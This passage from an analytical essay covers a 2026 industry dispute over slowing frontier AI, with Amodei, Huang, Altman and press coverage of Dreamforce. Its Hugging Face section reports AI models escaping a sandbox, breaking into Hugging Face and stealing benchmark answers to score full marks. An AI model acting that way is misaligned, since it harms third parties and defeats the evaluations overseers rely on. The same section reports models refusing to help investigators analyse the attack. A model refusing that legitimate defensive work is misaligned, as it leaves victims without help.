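Amodei's main economic answer to this case is his estimate at Dreamforce that businesses get perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the value that existing models already offer. 虎嗅网 has the fullest account of it. Benioff had asked what the business managers in the hall and watching online should do. Amodei replied with a story about Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, who keeps his sales records in Salesforce but now asks Claude about them instead of searching through dashboards. Smith asks for the week's ten largest deals and the ten that Anthropic is most likely to lose, then what the stalled deals have in common and how to rescue them. Amodei's point was that the models can already do this, but very few organisations have learned to use them this way.

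If businesses have captured 5 to 10 per cent of the value of existing AI models, they could get ten to twenty times as much from AI without any better models. If the value they capture doubled every year, they would take more than three years to capture the rest starting from 10 per cent, and more than four starting from 5 per cent. Amodei wants only an extra year or two, so on his figures businesses would still have plenty to gain from existing models when the slowdown ended.

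Electrification is a good historical precedent for slow adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David examined why electric motors did so little for American productivity at first. Power stations could supply factories by the 1880s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the new motors. Huang's comparison with an industrial revolution somewhat supports Amodei, because slow adoption by factories caused most of the delay in that case.

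Still, the sales story is one example, and Amodei gave no measurement to support the percentage. Calculating it would require knowing how much every business would gain by using today's models as well as possible, and nobody knows that. The figure also gave the customers in the hall a reason to buy more.

Even if the figure is correct, businesses may not be able to capture the remaining value with the models they have. If an agent must complete twenty steps without a mistake and gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole job about 36 per cent of the time, and a person has to check everything. At 99 per cent a step it finishes 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 98 per cent. A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn a demonstration into a tool that a business can rely on. Capturing some of the 90 per cent may depend on that improvement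 rather than on better managers.

Anthropic's own sales fit either explanation. Its annual revenue run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026). During those months, customers were learning to use AI and Anthropic was also releasing better models.

The estimate leaves out the benefits that only stronger models could bring, most importantly in medicine. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If stronger models would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying the models by one year would mean about a million more deaths. Nobody knows whether a tenth is the right proportion, but a loss of that size could outweigh any amount of lost office productivity. Amodei can't dismiss this argument, because he expects AI to cure most major diseases.

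At the All-In Summit, according to 龙玥's transcript, Huang said AI is already superhuman in narrow fields such as protein synthesis and virtual screening, where computers search for promising drugs. Amodei doesn't want to slow down these specialised models. If they make most of the medical discoveries, slowing frontier development would delay few cures, though Huang didn't intend his remark to support that conclusion. If the discoveries need a general model that can plan and run research, as Amodei seems to expect, a slowdown would delay many more.

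### Trump's phone call

The argument had become openly political the day before Dreamforce. On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang during his interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. The crowd applauded, Stanciuc reports. The hosts were the investors who present the All-In podcast, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, saying, "The robots will not be taking over," and then, "The whole thing is a hoax." According to 황세웅, Trump added that the country must handle AI very cautiously and wisely but must not bring the industry to a halt, and Huang answered, "That's right, Mr President." Amodei had not proposed a halt.

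Trump then said that people who oppose AI were playing into the hands of those who didn't want to see it succeed, and "that could be political people. It could also be China." Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

The press disagreed about what "that" referred to. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* and 虎嗅网 both took it to mean the slowdown. In Stanciuc's account, Huang was answering the remark about political opponents and China, so he was more likely promising that those people would not get their way. That would include resisting a slowdown they had brought about. Huang can't have meant that no lab would ever slow down, because he said in the same interview that a lab should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control.

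Huang certainly agreed with the president in general terms. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that he also told Trump "everybody wins in the AI race of America". After the call, Huang praised Trump for holding to his view when polls showed most people opposed it.

Trump alone made several of the boldest economic claims that day. He called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", according to The Straits Times, said they make people and states wealthy, and complained about states that refuse to permit them. He also said that about $20 trillion of investment was flowing into the United States. These claims don't show how fast the models themselves should improve.

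### Whether a slowdown would help China

Trump and Huang both brought up China, but they made different arguments. Trump suggested that China might be behind the push for a slowdown or might profit from it, and he said that whoever wins AI wins everything. He offered no evidence in the reported remarks that China was behind the push, and the best-known warnings came from people who had worked at American labs.

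In the July interview with Axios (2026), Huang said that overreacting to AI's dangers could slow its adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. At the All-In Summit, according to 황세웅's paraphrase, he cited competition with China as a reason for the United States not to slow down. He said that China treats AI as a way to raise industrial productivity and is catching up quickly, helped by its many engineers and its manufacturing base.

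An invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and work at half speed for two years while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Americans make one year of progress and the Chinese make two, so the Americans finish three months behind. If the slowdown lasts only one year, they finish three months ahead.

Now suppose a shortage of chips holds the Chinese labs to two-thirds of their normal speed. Over the two years they make sixteen months of progress, and the Americans finish five months ahead. Amodei answers the China objection by proposing to restrict chip exports and protect American models from theft, and the example shows how much his plan depends on those measures. The example probably understates the American lead, because labs that are behind often learn from the leader's products and published methods, and a slower leader gives them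 less to copy.

Huang wants the opposite policy on chips. In May 2025 he called the American export controls a failure, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. This is a serious argument, since China may become harder to restrain once it no longer needs American suppliers. But it fits poorly with the warning about a slowdown, because someone whose main worry was a shrinking American lead would at least want to consider keeping the best chips at home.

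The China argument also addresses some dangers better than others. Speed helps prevent the military or commercial disadvantage that a country with weaker AI may face. But if the danger is that people lose control of an AI system, building that system first offers no protection. Huang considers this danger negligible, so he can set the problem aside. A reader who doesn't will want the third step of Amodei's plan, an agreement with China, to succeed, but that step has the least support so far.

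### Nvidia's stake

Nvidia depends on AI more than almost any other large company. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, it reported revenue of about $216 billion, of which about $194 billion, or 90 per cent, came from data centres. Its sales have kept growing since. When the All-In hosts introduced Huang in September, one said revenue was up 97 per cent on the year before.

A few buyers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. In its filing for the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia disclosed that one direct customer provided 23 per cent of its revenue and another 16 per cent. Direct customers include manufacturers that put Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them on, so these two may not be the final users. But the final users are also few. Nvidia said that large cloud companies brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. These companies rent computing power to AI labs and also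 build their own models. If a handful of them cut their spending because the labs were training more slowly, Nvidia's revenue would soon fall.

Investors seem to have thought a slowdown would hurt Nvidia. Its shares fell 3.4 per cent on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, as technology stocks dropped on worries that spending would slow. The fall took more than $100 billion off the value of the world's most valuable company in a day. Investors may have been wrong, since businesses would still need chips to run existing models. Safety work also needs chips, and Huang expects the computing power that labs use for evaluation to grow tenfold.

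Amodei's position on exports threatens Nvidia more directly. When Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter. Huang therefore has a financial reason to oppose both the slower training at home and the tighter export controls that Amodei supports.

Huang's interests also conflict. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it supplies chips to most of the labs whose safety he was discussing. He told the All-In audience that he works closely with these companies and regretted having to argue with them in public. If he had wanted only to please his customers, he would have kept quiet about Amodei's essay.

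### The charges against Amodei

Huang accused Amodei of self-interest well before the essay. When reporters in Paris asked him in June 2025 about Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. According to Nolan, his first complaint was that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary" that nobody but Anthropic should work on it. He added that Amodei also believes AI is too expensive for anyone else to build, and that it should be left to Anthropic because it is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs.

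Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. It pointed out that he had called for a national transparency standard covering every AI developer, including Anthropic. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie in a podcast interview that summer.

The public record supports Anthropic on this point. Huang cited no statement in which Amodei asked for a monopoly, and the plan of September 2026 assumes that several companies will keep building frontier models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who both compete with Anthropic, endorsed the essay. They would have been unlikely to do so if it had left Anthropic without competitors.

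Their support is compatible with a weaker charge, that the plan suits the companies already at the frontier. Karpf makes a version of this charge when he writes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, that Amodei's proposals all benefit the company, and that it will revise them if they ever get in its way. A joint limit on capabilities would tend to preserve the existing order, which benefits the leader most. It would also save money, because a lab could sell its existing models for longer before paying to train the next one. If Amodei's 5 to 10 per cent figure is right and most of the value of existing models is still uncollected, both society and Anthropic lose less from a slowdown.

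The planned stock market listing makes the question more pressing. Anthropic and OpenAI have each confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator. 第一财经 reports that by 14 September neither company had published a prospectus or settled on a price or the amount to raise. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. People discussing the listing also quoted a potential market of $30 trillion, covering all the work that AI might take part in. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation, and the value of that work would be very different from one company's revenue.

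Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Willingness to delay the listing is a fair test of priorities, though a delay wouldn't in itself make any model safer. The more practical worry is that, after the listing, shareholders who paid for rapid growth will object if Anthropic holds back a model that its rivals are willing to sell. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit, but they would still face that pressure.

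The listing also gives Amodei a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's run rate had grown more than fivefold in about five months, and investors pay well for such growth. He could make the shares harder to sell by writing that he wants to slow down and that his product is potentially dangerous, unless investors take the danger as a sign of how powerful the product is.

Huang has suggested that alarm can create demand. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said of AI and the cybersecurity business at a Goldman Sachs conference the week before Amodei's essay, Scribner reports. The same suspicion applies to his own company, because later that month Nvidia launched products for keeping AI agents under control.

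Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, has also objected that the call for a slowdown is self-serving. He is no ally of Huang's. In 2025 his fund disclosed options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell, and he has criticised the accounting behind the AI boom. His suspicion is worth hearing because he has made money from distrusting what companies say about themselves, but it concerns Amodei's reasons for speaking, not whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

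### What a motive can show

A motive matters most when the listener has to take somebody's word. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether a slowdown is necessary. The reader thinks that Nvidia's chief executive would call it unnecessary 95 per cent of the time if that were true, and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, hearing him call it unnecessary should raise the reader's confidence that it is unnecessary from 50 per cent to

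0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

Huang's statement provides almost no evidence about whether a slowdown is necessary, because he would probably have made it either way. A statement against the speaker's interest is much more informative. If Huang had called a slowdown necessary, the same assumptions would raise the reader's confidence that it is necessary to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent.

By this standard, Huang's most informative remark is that labs that can't contain their experiments should close, because those labs use his chips. A listener learns very little from his "0%". Amodei's admission that Anthropic had incidents deserves more weight than his estimate of how much value customers have yet to collect. His decision to postpone a training run by two months deserves even more weight, because Anthropic gives something up by waiting. The delay is good evidence that he means what he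 says, though sincere people can still be wrong about AI.

A reader can check an argument, however, without trusting the person who made it, even if that person has a financial interest in the outcome. Huang's claim that product liability disciplines AI companies depends on how strong product liability law is. The claim that a slowdown would help China depends on the size of the American lead and on who can buy chips.

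But outsiders can't easily check some of the premises. Amodei's case for urgency relies heavily on what he has seen of AI speeding up research inside Anthropic, and Huang's confidence relies on what he believes about the labs' new sandboxes. On those points a reader does have to consider who is speaking. Outside evaluators with access to the labs would be useful whichever man is right.

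## How the press reported a split in Silicon Valley

Reporters who covered the same day at Dreamforce disagreed about who was on which side. Stanciuc described Huang as splitting from Amodei. The French LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) described Altman, Huang and Benioff as rejecting a slowdown together, with Amodei as a partial exception. Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, grouped Altman, who backed self-regulation, with Huang, who wanted no new rules. 钛媒体's *Altman 对话 Benioff*, a Chinese report on Altman's session, described Altman, Amodei and Huang as holding three different positions.

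The table compares eight reports from the first two days after the keynote. They were chosen because they differ, so they can't show which version most readers saw. The French, Korean and Chinese headlines are translations.

| Report | Headline | Who disagrees with whom | Huang's leading line | Is "don't release it" there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanciuc, The Next Web | "We don't need any new laws": Jensen Huang splits with Amodei at Dreamforce | Huang and Amodei | "We don't need any new laws" | Not in the headline or summary |
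| Kelly, ITPro | Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground | "Leading tech figures", at an impasse | None in the headline or summary | Not in the headline or summary |
| ABC7 San Francisco | AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce in San Francisco | All want safety; they dispute regulation | "Don't release it" | Yes, as the main quotation |
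| LeMagIT | The industry's bigwigs confirm it: slowing AI is not on the agenda | Altman, Huang and Benioff against a slowdown; Amodei half an exception | None in the headline or summary | Not in the headline or summary |
| 虎嗅网 | Three AI giants' chief executives debate on one stage | Amodei, Altman and Huang, three ways | "Run as fast as you can" | Yes, just before that phrase |
| Martin, Business Matters | Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe | Nobody; Altman and Huang seem to agree | No new regulations needed | Not in the headline or summary |
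| 정, iNews24 | "Pace AI" vs "solve it with technology" | Huang and Amodei | No new regulation needed | Yes, in the text |
| 钛媒体 | Altman talks to Benioff: will open models run out of control? | Amodei, Altman and Huang, three ways | Safety is an engineering problem | In other words, just after "run" |

Huang and Amodei did disagree over a joint slowdown and new laws, and it was the sharpest disagreement of the day. Stanciuc's headline was accurate in reporting a split. ABC7 San Francisco's version is also accurate, since both men called for safety, but it is less informative because any chief executive would have done so.

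LeMagIT's version looks the strangest. Its summary says the leaders unanimously rejected a slowdown, then adds that Amodei "leaves a small door open", three days after he had published an essay demanding one. But someone who had only listened to the keynote could honestly have formed that impression, because Amodei's brake story included so little about slowing down. Counting Altman among those who rejected a slowdown is harder to excuse, because he had publicly endorsed the essay.

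虎嗅网 noticed at least three positions, which most other outlets missed. Its headline is wrong about the debate, though, and the article itself says near the end that the three men never appeared in the same shot. It also has Huang speaking last, as if he were answering the other two. According to 钛媒体, Altman spoke last that day, so Huang couldn't have replied to him.

Reporters described a battle, and Kelly's summary calls the situation an impasse. But 虎嗅网 reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed on the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been holding private talks about frontier safety for weeks. They had reportedly begun to discuss a permanent industry safety body.

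### What the missing condition does

Both Chinese reports print "run as fast as you can" with a condition. 虎嗅网 puts the advice to hold back a doubtful product before the phrase. 钛媒体 puts the condition after it and makes it broader, with Huang saying to run as hard as you can, but to stop and get it right if you feel that the company is out of control or the product is unsafe. 钛媒体's version is very close to what Huang had said at the All-In Summit a day earlier. He may have repeated himself, or the writer may have merged the two appearances. If 钛媒体's wording is right, "you" meant someone running a company, and the condition could apply before there was any product to release.

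Either of Huang's remarks can mislead readers when quoted alone. Those who see only "run as fast as you can" will probably conclude, wrongly, that he doesn't care whether AI is safe. "Don't release it" could lead them to think he agrees with Amodei, which is arguably a worse mistake because it hides the dispute altogether. ABC7 San Francisco avoids this second mistake by also reporting that Huang saw no need for new laws.

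The condition changes how careful Huang sounds much more than it changes his policy, since he opposes a joint slowdown with or without it. Stanciuc's summary line uses the phrase without the condition, so it represents Huang's position fairly but explains his reasons poorly. This makes him easy to dismiss, and readers who dismiss him won't ask whether his rule would work, which is the more useful question to debate.

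Reading an article doesn't always correct the impression its headline gives. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, gave people articles under headlines that were accurate but stressed a minor point. In one article, burglaries had fallen over a decade but risen very slightly in the last year, and one version of the headline mentioned only the rise. The headlines affected the conclusions people drew, even though people had the whole article to read. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, found that about three quarters of the time, Facebook users shared links without opening them first.

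Press coverage left out a second of Huang's conditions that week. CBS News's 18 September headline quoted "as fast as we can" without the words that followed in the interview, "but not faster than we should". The next day, Dina's headline contrasted Huang's advice that labs should pace themselves with his "0%", but the two answer different questions and don't contradict each other.

### What Altman said

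Altman's most quoted line had a similar problem. He said the world was right to be afraid that some AI companies "could get too much power", exert undue influence on the economy and push a worldview on people. The short headline of Constantin (2026), *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, makes this sound like a warning about AI itself. The article's longer headline helps by adding the words "on AI power".

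It was Altman's first public appearance since Coxon's resignation post had spread the week before. Benioff asked what was behind the events of the past few days, and Altman answered that the models had come further and faster than people expected. He said that ChatGPT's model could barely hold a conversation at launch, and that models now write complicated software and solve Millennium Prize problems. According to 钛媒体, his example was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that about 10,000 agents running an internal model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours.

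Constantin reports that Altman named two big challenges. One was "a loss of control accident" or something else going seriously wrong, and the other was too much concentration of power. He said the industry had to find a narrow path between them. The path is narrow because some remedies for one danger make the other worse. If governments let only a few closely watched companies build frontier models, an accident may become less likely, but those companies become more powerful. Neither Huang's release rule nor Amodei's pacing plan does much about concentration of power.

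#### The Hugging Face attack

Altman called the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's worst accident so far. The models stole the answers to the benchmark they were taking and scored full marks. 钛媒体 reports that Altman called this an alignment problem because his team had not taught the models that they must not break out, hack or steal the answers, however much someone wants a top score.

Huang later called it a containment problem as well. A company can deal with containment by building a stronger sandbox, but a model that will steal to get a good score will still have that tendency in every customer's system.

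Altman also said that Hugging Face had asked one of OpenAI's competitors for a security model to defend itself but had not received one. 钛媒体 adds that when Hugging Face's staff later tried to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran a Chinese open model on their own machines to go through more than 17,000 log entries.

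This story is awkward for anyone whose main advice is to hold products back, because a model that a company withholds from attackers is also unavailable to most of the people they attack. It also supports a separate claim by Huang. When Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face on 3 September, he wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, as an open model did in this case.

Altman agreed that nobody should stop open models, but he thought that open models capable of serious damage were not far off and that huge cyber threats were certain to come. Huang's condition matters much more for such models. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can withdraw it if it causes problems, but the maker of an open model can't get it back once other people have downloaded it. For open models, "stop and get it right" therefore works only before release.

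Altman didn't sound like he was about to stop. 虎嗅网 reports that he described a third stage of AI, after chatbots that answer questions and agents that carry out tasks. In this stage, AI runs constantly in the background and acts before anyone asks.

#### "Only if our rivals do"

Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay on X within hours and promised that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees. On stage he was more critical, saying he was a little disappointed by the discussion, in which some companies said they would be responsible only if others were too. He thought the public would naturally wonder what such a company would do if a rival behaved badly, and would rather hear that it will act safely whatever anyone else does.

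虎嗅网 takes this as a dig at Amodei, and it probably was. The dig is only partly fair, because Anthropic had committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anybody. Amodei made the slowdown depend on other companies for a good reason. If two labs would both reach a dangerous level of capability in twelve months, a six-month delay by only one of them would still leave the world with a dangerous model in twelve months, while a delay by both would push that back to eighteen.

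A stronger sandbox is different, because it reduces the danger from a lab's own models whatever its rivals do. So a company can reasonably promise good safety practices unconditionally while making its pace depend partly on others. Altman may well think so too. In November, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which rely on the labs agreeing to them. His remarks at Dreamforce are still a useful warning, because "we'll slow down if they do" easily turns into "we can't be expected to fix this until they do".

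### Where Altman agrees with Huang

Altman and Huang disagree on most other points, but both think a company is responsible for its own safety and shouldn't wait for its competitors. On that point Altman was closer to Huang than to Amodei at Dreamforce, which is presumably why Martin and LeMagIT grouped him with Huang.

| Question | Amodei | Altman and OpenAI | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the labs slow down together? | Yes | Altman endorsed the call, but says responsibility can't depend on rivals | No; a lab in trouble should slow itself |
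| Should outsiders check the labs? | Yes, from inside, and by law | Yes, from inside; OpenAI backs a legal requirement for outside checks | Supports third-party auditors |
| Are new laws needed? | Yes | Yes, at least for outside checks | No, at least for general models |
| Do the labs need an antitrust exemption? | They need government support, perhaps in this form | No | No |

The last row concerns an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate on safety. 钛媒体 reports that on the day of the keynote, Lehane told a round table of lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI saw no need for one. Huang also calls an exemption unnecessary, but probably for the opposite reason. OpenAI was already talking to its rivals and seems to think that current law allows it, while Huang doesn't want the labs to coordinate a slowdown.

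At the same round table, Lehane backed one part of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. That part would make the largest developers hire licensed outside bodies to keep assessing how well the developers control catastrophic risks. A body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, which would also stop states from writing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules.

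A legal duty to let outsiders in would be a new law, so on this question OpenAI was closer to Amodei than to Huang on the same day that Huang said no new law was needed. This doesn't fit LeMagIT's summary, in which Altman prefers self-regulation to any legal constraint. A reporter in San Francisco could easily have missed what Lehane was saying in Washington.

Martin's headline, that the world "should trust AI firms", is also doubtful. In 钛媒体's Chinese version, Altman says that the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing, but he immediately adds that the public wants an unconditional promise. He seems to have been describing a standard that companies ought to meet, which the headline turns into a request for faith, though it's hard to be sure from a translation.

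A better reason to be wary of Altman's support for pacing is that he said the same evening that OpenAI had made recursive self-improvement a focus of its research. Jakub Pachocki had explained in his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. It is also the work Amodei most wants to slow. A company can support limits on such work while pursuing it at full speed, but its support doesn't require it to give anything up until the limits exist.

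### The rest of the two camps

정 reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed sympathy with Amodei's essay. Huang, Trump and several people around the president are on the other side. The two camps look less clearly defined on questions more specific than whether safety matters.

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He had registered his own AI company earlier that month. In 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of the largest models, while OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill. Musk and Altman were therefore on opposite sides of mandatory outside audits two years before they both applauded Amodei.

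Hassabis's position is more precise. On a panel with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would require coordination. Altman complained about that kind of condition at Dreamforce, but from Hassabis it sounds more like a description of the problem than an excuse.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2024 that the world would no longer put up with technology whose makers had not thought through safety, equity and trust. Amodei and Huang could both have said the same, so his remark doesn't place him in either camp on pacing.

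David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means an industry gaining control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups.

House Speaker Mike Johnson also objected to state laws. In June 2025 he defended a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would have implications for national security. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Someone who accepts Johnson's argument could still support a single set of federal rules in place of state ones, which is roughly what Obernolte's bill offers. Huang's claim that no new laws are needed goes further than what Johnson said then, so it is a stretch to say the two agree on leaving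 safety to companies.

### Critics outside the industry

Timnit Gebru, who disagrees with Sacks about almost everything else, also alleges regulatory capture. She is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out in 2020, and she won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026. In a 1 October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she calls the claims of existential risk overblown and says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Sacks fears that the labs will get rules that hurt their competitors, while Gebru fears that they will get to police themselves and escape the laws that already apply.

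Gebru says Musk, Altman and Amodei should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but are instead marketing them as all-knowing and superintelligent. The Hugging Face attack is an example. If an ordinary company's software broke into another business, people would call the software defective and ask who would pay. But when an AI company's software does it, people soon start talking about the future of humanity, which makes the defect sound like an achievement.

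But the attack also took skill, and a system can be both faulty and dangerously capable. The models that ignored an obvious rule also found the only way out of a sandbox. Gebru's doubts about what AI can do are now harder to sustain, though her argument about who should pay for harm has grown stronger. That argument applies less well to Amodei than to some others, because his published position keeps companies liable.

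Gebru has argued for years that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. She helped to measure some of that harm in *Gender Shades* (2018), a paper she wrote with Joy Buolamwini, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) introduces an interview in which she describes the environmental toll of data centres and says they aren't really necessary. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and that their consumption would roughly double by 2030.

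*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments that tested the distraction claim with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim for public opinion. The experiments didn't measure effects on legislators' time or newspaper space, which are more limited, and the coverage of Dreamforce gave very little space to biased software or power stations.

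Gebru doesn't fit either side of the split between Huang and Amodei. Like Huang, she doesn't believe AI will end the world and dislikes exempting AI companies from existing law, but she opposes the data centres his business depends on.

Karpf asks who should set the pace, and he doesn't see why it should be the head of an AI company. He also observes that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers will find either responsible leadership or more hucksterdom in it, depending on whether they already think Amodei is the good one or a huckster. The same is surely true of Huang's phrase, which is another reason the missing condition matters.

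Karpf mainly complains that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. This is too strong, since Amodei also wants compulsory evaluators. Karpf makes a better point about who writes the rules when he says that Amodei would have the government make every lab adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses. Such rules, though compulsory, could still favor Anthropic, which would have designed them and would find them easiest to obey.

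He prefers an idea from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. She argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in enforcing its rules and holding AI companies liable for the harm their products do. As chair in 2023, she said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Huang would agree with that sentence, but he uses existing law to argue for leaving the labs alone, not for investigating them as Khan does.

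Karpf aimed his question at Amodei, but it is at least as hard for Huang to answer. Under Huang's rule, the head of the company that wants to sell a model decides whether it is safe enough to release. The eight headlines in the table name four people, all of whom run technology companies.
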